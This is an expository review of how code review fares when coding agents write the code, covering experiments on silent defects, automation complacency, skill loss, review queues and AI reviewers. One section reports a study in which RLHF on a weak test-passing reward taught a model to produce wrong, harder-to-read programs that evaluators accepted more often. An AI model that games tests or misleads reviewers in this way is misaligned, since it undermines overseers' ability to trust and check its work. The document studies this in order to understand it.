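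*The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports that Tao and Kim found people did their tasks better when a mixed change had been separated into parts. They took about as long either way, so hurry doesn't explain the difference. Mixed changes are probably harder because the reader has to work out which lines belong together while also judging whether they are right. Splitting the change removes the first task, much as a good abstraction does.

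Much of the rest seems to come from a shortage of time. A team can get more careful reading by giving reviewers more hours, or by using something like Fagan's procedure on its riskiest code. Few teams would spend 23 hours on every change of 400 lines, and a reviewer who has 20 minutes will miss faults they could have found in three hours.

Reviewers also respond to the people around them. Khojah and colleagues describe teams in which reviewers approve a change and trust the author to deal with any remaining issues without a further check. Fagan insisted that managers never use inspection results to judge programmers. An author who expects a bad appraisal has a reason to dispute every error, and colleagues have a reason not to report them.

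Missing context is harder to fix with more time alone. Yang and colleagues examined 40 of the bugs in their collection and judged that 37 were real and that a reviewer could have detected them from the available material, including the rest of the codebase. They had already filtered out many unclear cases, so the proportion for all bugs is probably lower. But a reviewer with access to the relevant code may still not know where to look. The programmer who wrote the shop's orders module might see at once that −1 will cause trouble, while a colleague who has never opened that module could study the two new lines all afternoon and still approve them.

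## What changes when the author is an AI system

The colleague who reads the two new lines in the shop's stock module may not know that −1 causes trouble elsewhere, but the programmer who wrote them knew why they chose that value. If a coding agent wrote the lines, perhaps no person has ever thought about the choice.

Reviewers have the same limited working memory, and a diff leaves out the same information, whoever wrote the code. Code written by an AI could still be harder to judge, because no person knows the reasons for it, its tidy style hides signs of carelessness, reviewers are inclined to accept it when its tests pass, and a run of good results makes them less watchful.

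### Approving code without understanding it

Like Storey, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that writing code by hand forces people to understand it. To make a non-trivial change to unfamiliar code, a programmer must first work out how the code functions. Programmers who don't will usually fail, and they will notice. Spinellis calls this a "control gate". Someone reviewing an AI-generated change that has passed the automatic tests faces no such gate, so they can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it.

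The reviewer therefore has to judge their own understanding as well as the code. Spinellis cites two findings from psychology that people judge their own abilities badly. People with little skill at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it, and people believe they can explain everyday devices, such as can openers, in much more depth than they can. He concludes that junior programmers are most at risk of accepting faulty AI-generated code. That is plausible, but neither finding comes from a study of code review.

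Human authorship and review were never very reliable safeguards. The professionals studied by Böhme and colleagues usually diagnosed a fault correctly, yet more than a third of their repairs were wrong. A reviewer could also always approve human-written code without understanding it. Coding agents reduce the number of people who have to understand a change. A human author needed some grasp of it, and a good reviewer added a second opinion. With an agent, the person who requested the change may be the only one who reads it.

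### Missing reasons and missing cues

A reviewer who wonders about the −1 can ask a human author, who might explain the choice and admit that they never checked which other modules use the function. A coding agent can also give an explanation that may well be right. But if nobody saved a record of the original work, an agent in a later session has to infer the reasons from the code, much as a person new to the code would.

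Some reviewers are more suspicious of code when it comes from an AI system. In an interview with Khojah and colleagues, a game developer said they would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same code from an AI system would immediately seem odd. Saving the prompt can help a little because it shows what the person asked the system to do, though not why the system wrote the code that way.

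Reviewers can also use style as a cue, since a misspelt name or an outdated comment may mean that the programmer was hurried and the code nearby needs a closer look. Spinellis adds that many human mistakes, such as slips or misapplied rules, are visible to a colleague who thinks differently. He argues that AI-generated code looks plausible even when it is faulty because language models produce the most probable continuation of a text. This explanation is incomplete, since the most probable code is often correct for the same reason. People also write plausible faults, and the shop's "more than 50" would look fine from any author. But if all the code is equally tidy, reviewers can no longer use tidiness to decide where to look.

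Passing tests also become less useful to the reviewer. A coding agent can run the tests and revise its code until they pass. Suppose it writes 100 changes, 30 of them faulty, and the tests expose 20 of the faults. If the agent repairs those 20, the reviewer receives 100 changes that pass every test, including ten with faults the tests can't detect. A careful human author who tests before submitting creates the same situation, but an agent can do this for every change with little effort, so passing tests no longer distinguish careful work from the rest.

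### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* described a more general problem. As *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, automating routine work turns the people who did it into supervisors but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. A programmer who no longer writes ordinary code, for example, gets less practice at recognising when such code is wrong.

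Later research on automation found that reliable systems also make people monitor them less, which psychologists call automation complacency. A related tendency is automation bias, which is trusting a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Spinellis distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes: accepting wrong suggestions, such as a duplicated routine, and failing to notice what the system left out, such as a test.

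Some simple arithmetic shows why vigilance is hard to keep up. If one change in 50 contains a serious fault, someone who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 98% of the time. Someone who reads 20 changes with perfect care has a chance of

0.98^20 ≈ 67%

of finding nothing at all. Careful reading usually brings no visible reward, and skipping it usually brings no visible penalty.

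Interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues with 12 regular users of AI tools fit this account. One user said that once the system was clearly doing a good job, they stopped checking and let it work. Another looked closely at an agent's actions only when something failed. Several adjusted their checking to the stakes and the time available, which can be a sensible way to use limited attention. It becomes risky when someone skips the check on a harder task because the system did well on a series of easy ones.

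People can be complacent about a system even if they distrust it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the tools' output and 46% distrusted it. Someone who distrusts AI-written code in general can still approve a particular change that looks right and passes its tests.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

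Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment to test how well people check a coding agent's work on short Python tasks, such as merging overlapping class times in a timetable. The agent wrote the code for each task, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the task description. The code also had to pass automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

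The researchers controlled whether the agent's first version was correct. Some versions contained a silent defect, a fault the available tests do not reveal.

| Agent's code | Automatic checks | How a participant could notice the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | There was none |
| Silent defect | Pass | By reading the code or testing the right case |
| Visible failure | Fail | From a comment next to the failed checks |

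Each participant did six tasks in two rounds, with one of each kind per round. The analysis covers 36 people aged 19 to 35, who needed only basic Python to take part. Six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

The participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Most of those who missed it had made some effort to check. The researchers followed each task through the steps of a successful check.

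| Step | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| They examined a risk specific to this task | 40 |
| They produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| They recognised the fault | 30 |
| They repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two further defects without such a targeted check. The largest loss came before the second step, because many people only reran the provided example or asked the agent to check its own code. In a billing task, the program was supposed to total each member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Neither the provided example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Participants had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, which should total zero. In five tasks, participants misread evidence of the fault that was on their screens.

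Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed it. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they caught the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, but mainly when compared with the same person's rating of another task.

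The outcomes differed more clearly in time spent. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap must be repair time, since only people who find a defect go on to fix it. Successful participants also spent more of their time without typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably showed who would succeed.

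The 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people caught the billing fault, but only one of 12 caught the timetable fault, which merged back-to-back classes. The code treated two classes as overlapping when one ended just as the next started, a boundary mistake much like the shop's "more than 50".

Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They were better at choosing what to check and at interpreting what they found, but they did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap.

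Vigilance may also fade quickly after a visible failure. When a silent defect came directly after one, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in only one of 11. This fits complacency, but the 11 tasks come from just six people, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily noticed visible failures, but give no detection rate to compare with the 39%. It is unsurprising that participants noticed these failures, because they could not move on until the checks passed.

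Nobody in the experiment checked the same code from a human colleague, so it doesn't show that people check AI-written code less well than human-written code. Experience probably matters, since advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups were very small. One participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. People can run several checks, feel sure of the result and still never test the case that would expose the defect, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to professional work.

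### When reviewers think an AI system wrote the code

Khojah and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to human-written code when they believe that an AI system wrote it. They took Python code from two open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to make sure that people had written it. They shortened it into four files of about 77 lines, added faults and labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Some reviewers saw each passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

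The reviewers were 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry. While they read, an eye tracker recorded their fixations (the moments when the eyes rest on one spot) and saccades (the jumps between those spots). The researchers treated longer fixation as more time spent processing the code, and shorter saccades as a sign of more thorough reading.

Reviewers fixated longer on labelled code. The label made little difference on very short or simple passages, but on a complex 25-line passage it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The length of the jumps between fixations did not change. Many reviewers believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings suggest that they had read it in the same way for longer.

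The label also contained the supposed prompt, and 14 reviewers said they used it. Some treated it as a requirement and switched between it and the code, while others read it first as an explanation. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt, rather than from distrust of AI. Twelve reviewers changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to focus on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less tended to focus on whether the logic was right.

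The experiment did not measure whether anyone found the faults, and the researchers told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Extra time might have helped, since Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. But participants might also have used the time to reread the same lines without a new idea of what could be wrong. In the silent-defect experiment, more activity helped only when it targeted the right risk.

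Other labelling experiments also found that the supposed author affects where people look. Bertram and colleagues, as summarised by Khojah and colleagues, found that reviewers shifted their attention from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written a repair. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), Yabesi, Amini and colleagues gave 37 students identical repairs labelled as the work of a senior or a junior developer. The label changed how the students divided their attention but not how well they performed. However, the paper's description of its method is inconsistent and in places seems to belong to a different experiment, so the result is weak evidence.

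In these results, professionals slow down when a label reminds them that an AI wrote the code. This counts against the idea that people approve AI-written code with little scrutiny because a machine wrote it. A one-hour session can't show whether they would still slow down after months of labelled code that nearly always works.

### Whether AI help weakens the skills that review needs

If Bainbridge is right, supervisors will also lose skill, or never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second possibility with 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, and half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

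The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a fellow, sells coding tools, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

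The gap was largest on debugging questions, which is worrying because reviewers of AI-written code need that skill. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Recordings of the sessions showed large differences within the AI group.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
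|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Generated the code first, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

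Participants who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as those who worked without it, while those who left the thinking to it scored far worse. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also points out that the groups are small and that the study reports no formal test of where the effect is concentrated.

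Research outside this experiment is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. It also describes trials totaling 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though those who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with.

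AI help therefore seems able to either teach people or replace their learning, depending on how they use it. The quiz came directly after a single session, so it measures how much people learned about a new library. It doesn't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which would take years to find out. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents than with a chat assistant, because agents require less thought from the user, but they did not test this.

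### Training that rewards code for looking correct

Training could also make an AI system harder to check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Collecting ratings is expensive, so developers usually train on an automatic substitute for the human raters. If the raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, training doesn't discourage it and may favour answers with that kind of mistake over answers with mistakes the raters notice.

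Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with a small model that wrote solutions to difficult programming problems. In a pilot, human evaluators tested each program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers used passing the two simplest tests for a problem as a stand-in for human approval and rewarded the model for it. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

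| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training the model raised the rate at which evaluators approved its programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely made the programs more correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

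Code can become harder to judge by being tangled as well as by being polished. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated conditions and loops, which made them harder to read. The evaluators could not follow the logic and had to rely on their tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's solution to the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the evaluator's first test.

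The model did not need to intend any of this. Training rewarded any code that passed two easy tests, including code that handled only the easy cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the programs improved and incorrect ones misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the weak reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment is dated as evidence about current systems. The model was tiny by today's standards, the problems were puzzles rather than changes to a working codebase, and the reward only approximated human approval. A 2026 paper by Kaufman and colleagues, cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, supports one of the experiment's premises. It found that programmers judged AI-written assertions (statements in code that check whether a value is what it should be) poorly and with too much confidence. This finding concerns human judgment,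 not how training changes a model. But the experiment's mechanism does not depend on the model's size, and it could recur wherever developers reward an agent for passing tests that cover only part of what the program must do.

### Whether AI-written code has more faults

Weaker review matters less if there are fewer faults to find. If code contains ten faults and reviewers catch 60% of them, an average of four slip through. If it contains eight and reviewers catch 40%, an average of 4.8 slip through, so code with fewer faults can still cause more failures if its faults are harder to see. If AI-written code improves faster than review gets worse, fewer faults will slip through.

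Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a New Relic survey in which technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's code at review, praising its clean structure and consistent style. According to New Relic, the AI-generated code caused close to twice as many critical problems once in use. New Relic sells software for monitoring running systems, so it benefits when companies worry about failures.

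That would fit the idea that polish hides faults, but colleagues had reviewed the human code used for comparison, while most of the teams said they often released AI-generated code without checking it line by line. The difference could therefore come from the missing review rather than the author.

The same difficulty affects research on "vibe coding", in which people judge AI-written code by running it instead of reading it. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of declining code quality and of security failures in released applications. By definition, nobody has read such code properly, so evidence about it can't show how AI-written code performs when carefully reviewed. Michels and colleagues give vendors' publications the lowest grade in their ranking of sources.

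*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* covers 126 studies from 2020 to June 2026, many of them about models that few people still use. One, by Pearce and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code from an early version of GitHub Copilot. Such a figure can't show that AI is worse than people without a matching figure for people who wrote the same programs. The comparisons with human code by Cotroneo and colleagues and in the tests of agent-written Linux utilities gave less alarming results, except for the security vulnerabilities that Cotroneo and colleagues found.

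There is somewhat better evidence about which faults are hard to find. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* describes a questionnaire in which 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors the easiest to notice and fix. They found misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and unhandled cases the hardest to diagnose, and thought these resembled human mistakes. Reviewers are also least likely to see these faults in a diff, because each can look like sensible code for a slightly different task.

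## When code arrives faster than people can read it

Finding a hidden fault takes time, but a coding agent can write a change in minutes, so a team can now receive more code than its members have time to read. Some companies already write very little code by hand. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Spotify claimed in February 2026 that its developers had not written a line of code since December.

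### How much one person can read in a day

Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, the upper limit that Smart Bear recommended after the Cisco study, and can keep this up for four hours a day. That person covers

400 × 4 = 1,600 lines a day

If coding agents add 10,000 lines a day and one person can read 1,600, the team needs 6.25 people to read them all. That reading speed is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Fagan's inspections took more than 23 hours of staff time for 400 lines. At that rate, 10,000 lines a day would occupy about 147 people, each inspecting code for four hours a day.

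Many lines need less attention than this, such as those that only rename a variable. Developers also discard much of what agents write before anyone reviews it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the users' commits (saved sets of changes). But the calculation leaves no time for opening other files, which is how a reviewer would find the problem with the shop's −1. Whatever the right speed is, a team whose agents write twice as much code must spend twice as many hours reading, unless its members read less of the code or read it less carefully.

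### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

Reviews slow down well before the team reaches its limit. In the simplest standard model of a queue, changes arrive at random, on average λ a day. The team reviews them one at a time in order of arrival and can clear an average of μ a day, though some take longer than others. The mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (μ − λ)

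For a team that can clear five changes a day, this gives:

| New changes a day | Mean time per change | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4 days | 1 |
| 4 | 1 day | 4 |
| 4.5 | 2 days | 9 |
| 4.8 | 5 days | 24 |
| 5 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When new changes rise by 20%, from 4 to 4.8 a day, each one takes five times as long to get through review. This happens because changes arrive unevenly. On a quiet day the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the spare hours for a busy day. As arrivals approach the reviewers' capacity, there are fewer quiet days for clearing the backlog.

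The model leaves out changes that reviewers send back, which rejoin the queue once the author has corrected them. If one review in ten ends this way, four new changes a day require about 4.4 reviews, and the average time per change doubles to two days, not counting the time spent on corrections. If one in five ends this way, the team has to do five reviews a day and never catches up.

A more serious omission is that reviewers under pressure read less carefully. Suppose new changes double from four a day to eight. The team can keep the average time at one day by clearing nine changes a day instead of five, but reviewers then spend 44% less time on each change. If they find a constant number of faults per hour, as reviewers roughly did at Cisco, they will also find 44% fewer faults in each change, and a manager who watches only the waiting times would not notice.

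### More code, but no clear rise in finished work

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who study economics at Harvard University, looked for these effects in company records. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, their data cover 300 million work events, such as commits and pull requests, by more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. Chen and Stratton also used data from task-tracking systems such as Jira, where companies record finished tasks and features.

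TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes a study that used a difference-in-differences analysis, which relies on companies having adopted AI at different times. If pull requests rose by 15% at companies that had just adopted agents and by 5% elsewhere over the same months, the method would attribute the ten-percentage-point difference to the agents. This removes industry-wide trends, but not the effect of anything else a company changed at the same time, such as telling its staff to produce more. By the end of the period, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, leaving few others for comparison.

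| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Completed tasks and features | No statistically significant change |
| Time from submitting a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes | Share nearly doubled |
| Employees who review code | Share rose by 14% |

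TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. That includes the time authors spend on corrections, so it does not measure how long anyone spent reading.

The queueing model shows how a moderate rise in volume could contribute to such a delay. If the team that receives four changes a day and can clear five had 23% more arrivals and 14% more capacity, its average time per change would rise from 1 day to about 1.28 days. It would rise further if more changes were sent back for correction. The increase would be smaller for a team that started with more spare capacity.

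Chen and Stratton conclude that "code review becomes the bottleneck". Review did become more work, since every measure of it in the table rose. But a longer wait doesn't by itself explain why companies finished no more tasks. If 23% more pull requests enter review and all of them eventually pass, the company still merges 23% more changes, each about three and a half days later. Something else must also be keeping finished work flat. Reviewers may lose hours they would have spent on features, or each feature may take more pull requests, including repairs to earlier ones. Companies may also abandon more of the changes that agents propose.

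Chen and Stratton found no change in the tasks' size or complexity, so they ruled out the explanation that companies finished the same number of tasks but larger ones. The limit could also lie outside review. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the study, suggested that deciding what to build, testing and coordination between teams might hold companies back. The number of finished tasks may also have risen slightly, even though the study found no statistically significant rise.

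The preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. It also found no significant rise in features shipped, but Jellyfish said that pull requests were moving through review faster and that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. The difference may come from the tools. Chen and Stratton's related post, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, counted a company as an adopter once it had a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, which it treated as interactive tools at the time, and warned that agents might have very different effects. Review may have slowed when AI systems began to submit whole changes, though the samples and dates differ too.

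The same post tested whether faster coding freed engineers for other work. Before their companies adopted AI, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were ones AI could help with, mostly coding that needed little knowledge of the company. That share rose by one percentage point after adoption, so engineers seem to have received slightly more coding work rather than more time for planning or design.

Figures from Faros AI, another company that analyses engineering data, show much larger changes. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Faros found in 2025 that teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while the average pull request grew by 154% and review time by 91%. Together, the number and size of the pull requests imply

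1.98 × 2.54 ≈ 5

times as much code for 21% more tasks. A few enormous pull requests can inflate an average, and teams that take up AI eagerly may differ from others in many ways. Chen and Stratton's rise of 30% in lines of code is probably the better guide to what happens across a whole company.

### From commits to releases

The same pattern appears outside company records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools. They measured how developers' output changed after they adopted a tool, relative to similar developers. Tools that complete the current line raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But with autonomous agents, the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number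 of releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by 30%.

The drop in gains is steeper when measured from lines of code. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to "human bottlenecks" and estimate how far AI effort can replace human effort. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and grows as one can more easily replace the other. The estimate is 0.25, which is low. In the usual textbook formula, with equal weight on both inputs, that elasticity gives

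output = ((A^−3 + H^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, each measured relative to its starting level of 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but for any weights, output has a ceiling that only more human effort can lift.

The estimate summarises the pattern in the data, so we can't tell from it which human task is the bottleneck. It could be review, testing or deciding what is worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage. If usage is limited by how much software people want, faster review would not increase it. The elasticity may rise as AI systems take over more of the later steps.

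### A company that ordered twice the output

A company with a growing review queue can let it grow, add reviewers or change how it reviews code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers at one company for 28 months. This period began before most of them used AI, included a company-wide order to double output with it, and ended when AI tools wrote most of their code. According to a summary by Daniel Vaughan (2026), the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The gains were concentrated in newer repositories (44%), and the 12% rise in older code was not significant.

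Yet the share of pull requests that the company merged hardly changed (+0.006), and neither did the share it later reverted, or undid (−0.004). This is some evidence that quality held, since the developers would presumably have reverted more of the new code if it had been full of obvious failures.

Developers revert a change only if they notice a failure, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it, so the revert rate leaves out defects that haven't yet caused trouble. Suppose 4% of changes were faulty before the order and developers caught and reverted half of these, for a revert rate of 2%. If 6% were faulty afterwards but the busier developers caught and reverted only a third, the rate would still be 2%. However, the number of faulty changes left in the code would rise from 20 in the original 1,000 changes to 124 in the 3,100 that replaced them.

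Even if quality per change stayed the same, three times as many changes would bring three times as many faults. The flat merge rate is ambiguous too, because reviewers might approve the same share of changes whether or not they read them closely. Automated review also overtook human review during the period, so the company's experience is weak evidence of what would happen if people had to review all the changes themselves.

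How much repair a change later needs is a more sensitive measure than whether it is reverted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined pull requests from five coding agents in popular public repositories. In the 90 days after merging, the agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than changes written by people, and showed warning signs of security problems no more often. The paper suggests this may be because agents write cautious, conventional code or because people give them small, well-specified tasks.

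The comparison per line matters because the median pull request from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was about eight times as large as those of the other groups. With the same amount of follow-up per line, it would need about eight times as much in total. Ninety days is also a short time for finding faults that only particular inputs trigger.

*Beyond Code Generation* reports that in a 2025 survey by Google's DORA research programme of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, higher AI adoption was associated with faster but less stable software delivery. The data are self-reported and don't show whether the instability came from worse code or from releasing more of it.

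### Whether people keep reading

Developers describe a heavier review load. In a GitLab survey cited by IT Brew, 85% of 1,528 professionals agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab sells a platform for both. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) blamed the load on the number, size and quality of pull requests, pressure to be productive, and code authors who took too little responsibility for their changes. They also reported paying more attention to design and intent. That could be a good use of their time if other checks catch the small mistakes, but many of the faults in earlier sections were small, such as "more than" in place of "at least".

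Records of what reviewers do are harder to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed the history of public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. This suggests that teams became more careful after their initial enthusiasm. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

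Both could be true, since more changes can receive a review while each review becomes more superficial. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the choice of who counts as a reviewer could alone reverse their result. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets independent review more often than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if they count as the author.

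### Comprehension debt

Code that a team merges without understanding stays in the codebase. It adds to what practitioners call comprehension debt, the gap between what the team would need to understand to change its software safely and what its members do understand. As with borrowed money, the team benefits now, by working faster, but has more work later, when somebody has to diagnose a failure in code that no one knows.

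The debt can build up quickly. If agents add 10,000 lines a day and three reviewers read 1,600 each, 5,200 lines go unread every day, or 1.3 million in a year of 250 working days. Unread lines are a poor measure of the debt, though, because a team may never need to know the inner workings of a well-separated module, and a reviewer can read every line of a change and still not see what it will do. The debt can also grow without any new code, when people forget what they understood or leave the team.

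Agarwal and colleagues treat comprehension debt as one of 26 factors in a theory of how AI affects code review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and had a language model label the claims in a sample of 3,100. The researchers then worked out by hand how the factors might influence one another. They mainly conclude that the effect of AI depends on how expert a team's members are and how they organise review, and they present this as a theory to test. The documents show what practitioners believe, and people with strong opinions or products to sell probably wrote a disproportionate share of them.

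None of the company studies measured what developers understood. The closest evidence comes from the small experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Oertel and colleagues, in which people who worked with AI help did worse when later tested on that work. Both studied individuals doing short tasks, whereas comprehension debt builds up across a team and its codebase over months or years.

Researchers could measure the debt directly by regularly asking a team's members to predict the effect of a proposed change to their own system, or to find a planted fault in it, and checking whether they get worse as agents write more of the code. Merge rates, reverts and completed tasks can't replace such a test, because a team that no longer understands its software may still do well on all three until it faces a failure that neither its members nor its agents can explain.

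## Review by other AI systems

If people can't read everything that coding agents write, another AI system could read it for them. A review agent examines a proposed change and reports faults, usually as comments on the pull request. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's claim that its Copilot tool has done more than 60 million reviews, up tenfold in under a year, and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent. GitHub sells the tool, and these figures measure how much it is used rather than how many faults it finds.

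### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that teams should stop requiring a person to approve every change. He claims that agents can serve all four purposes of review more cheaply than people and on many more changes. To find faults, an agent can read the full file, all the tests and the history of each function, while a person reads a diff. It can enforce a common style by rewriting code that doesn't follow it. It can also spread knowledge and keep colleagues informed by writing explanations and updating the documentation whenever the team merges a change.

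Monperrus also calls human review of agent-written code a "dead end". In his view, it gives no real assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests when checking it properly would take too much effort. It also doesn't scale, because the review queue grows as agents write more. Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours on review and often wait more than a day for a response. He thinks the faults that only a person would catch no longer justify this time and delay.

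He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. People would also step in when an agent says it is unsure, or when a change depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Agents would approve everything else, which he expects to be the vast majority of changes.

Monperrus describes the paper as a synthesis of existing evidence, and some of its premises have much better support than others.

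| Premise | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Agents are capable programmers | On a benchmark of real GitHub issues, the share they resolved rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years |
| Agents find faults as well as people do | Studies of the quality of their comments and the kinds of faults they report, but not of their recall |
| People approve agents' code without real scrutiny | A 2015 paper about Microsoft, from before coding agents existed |
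| Human review can't keep up | Evidence that AI tools raise developers' output |
| Human review now costs more than it is worth | Figures for the costs, but none for the benefits |
| Agents can replace what people learn from reviewing | Assertion |

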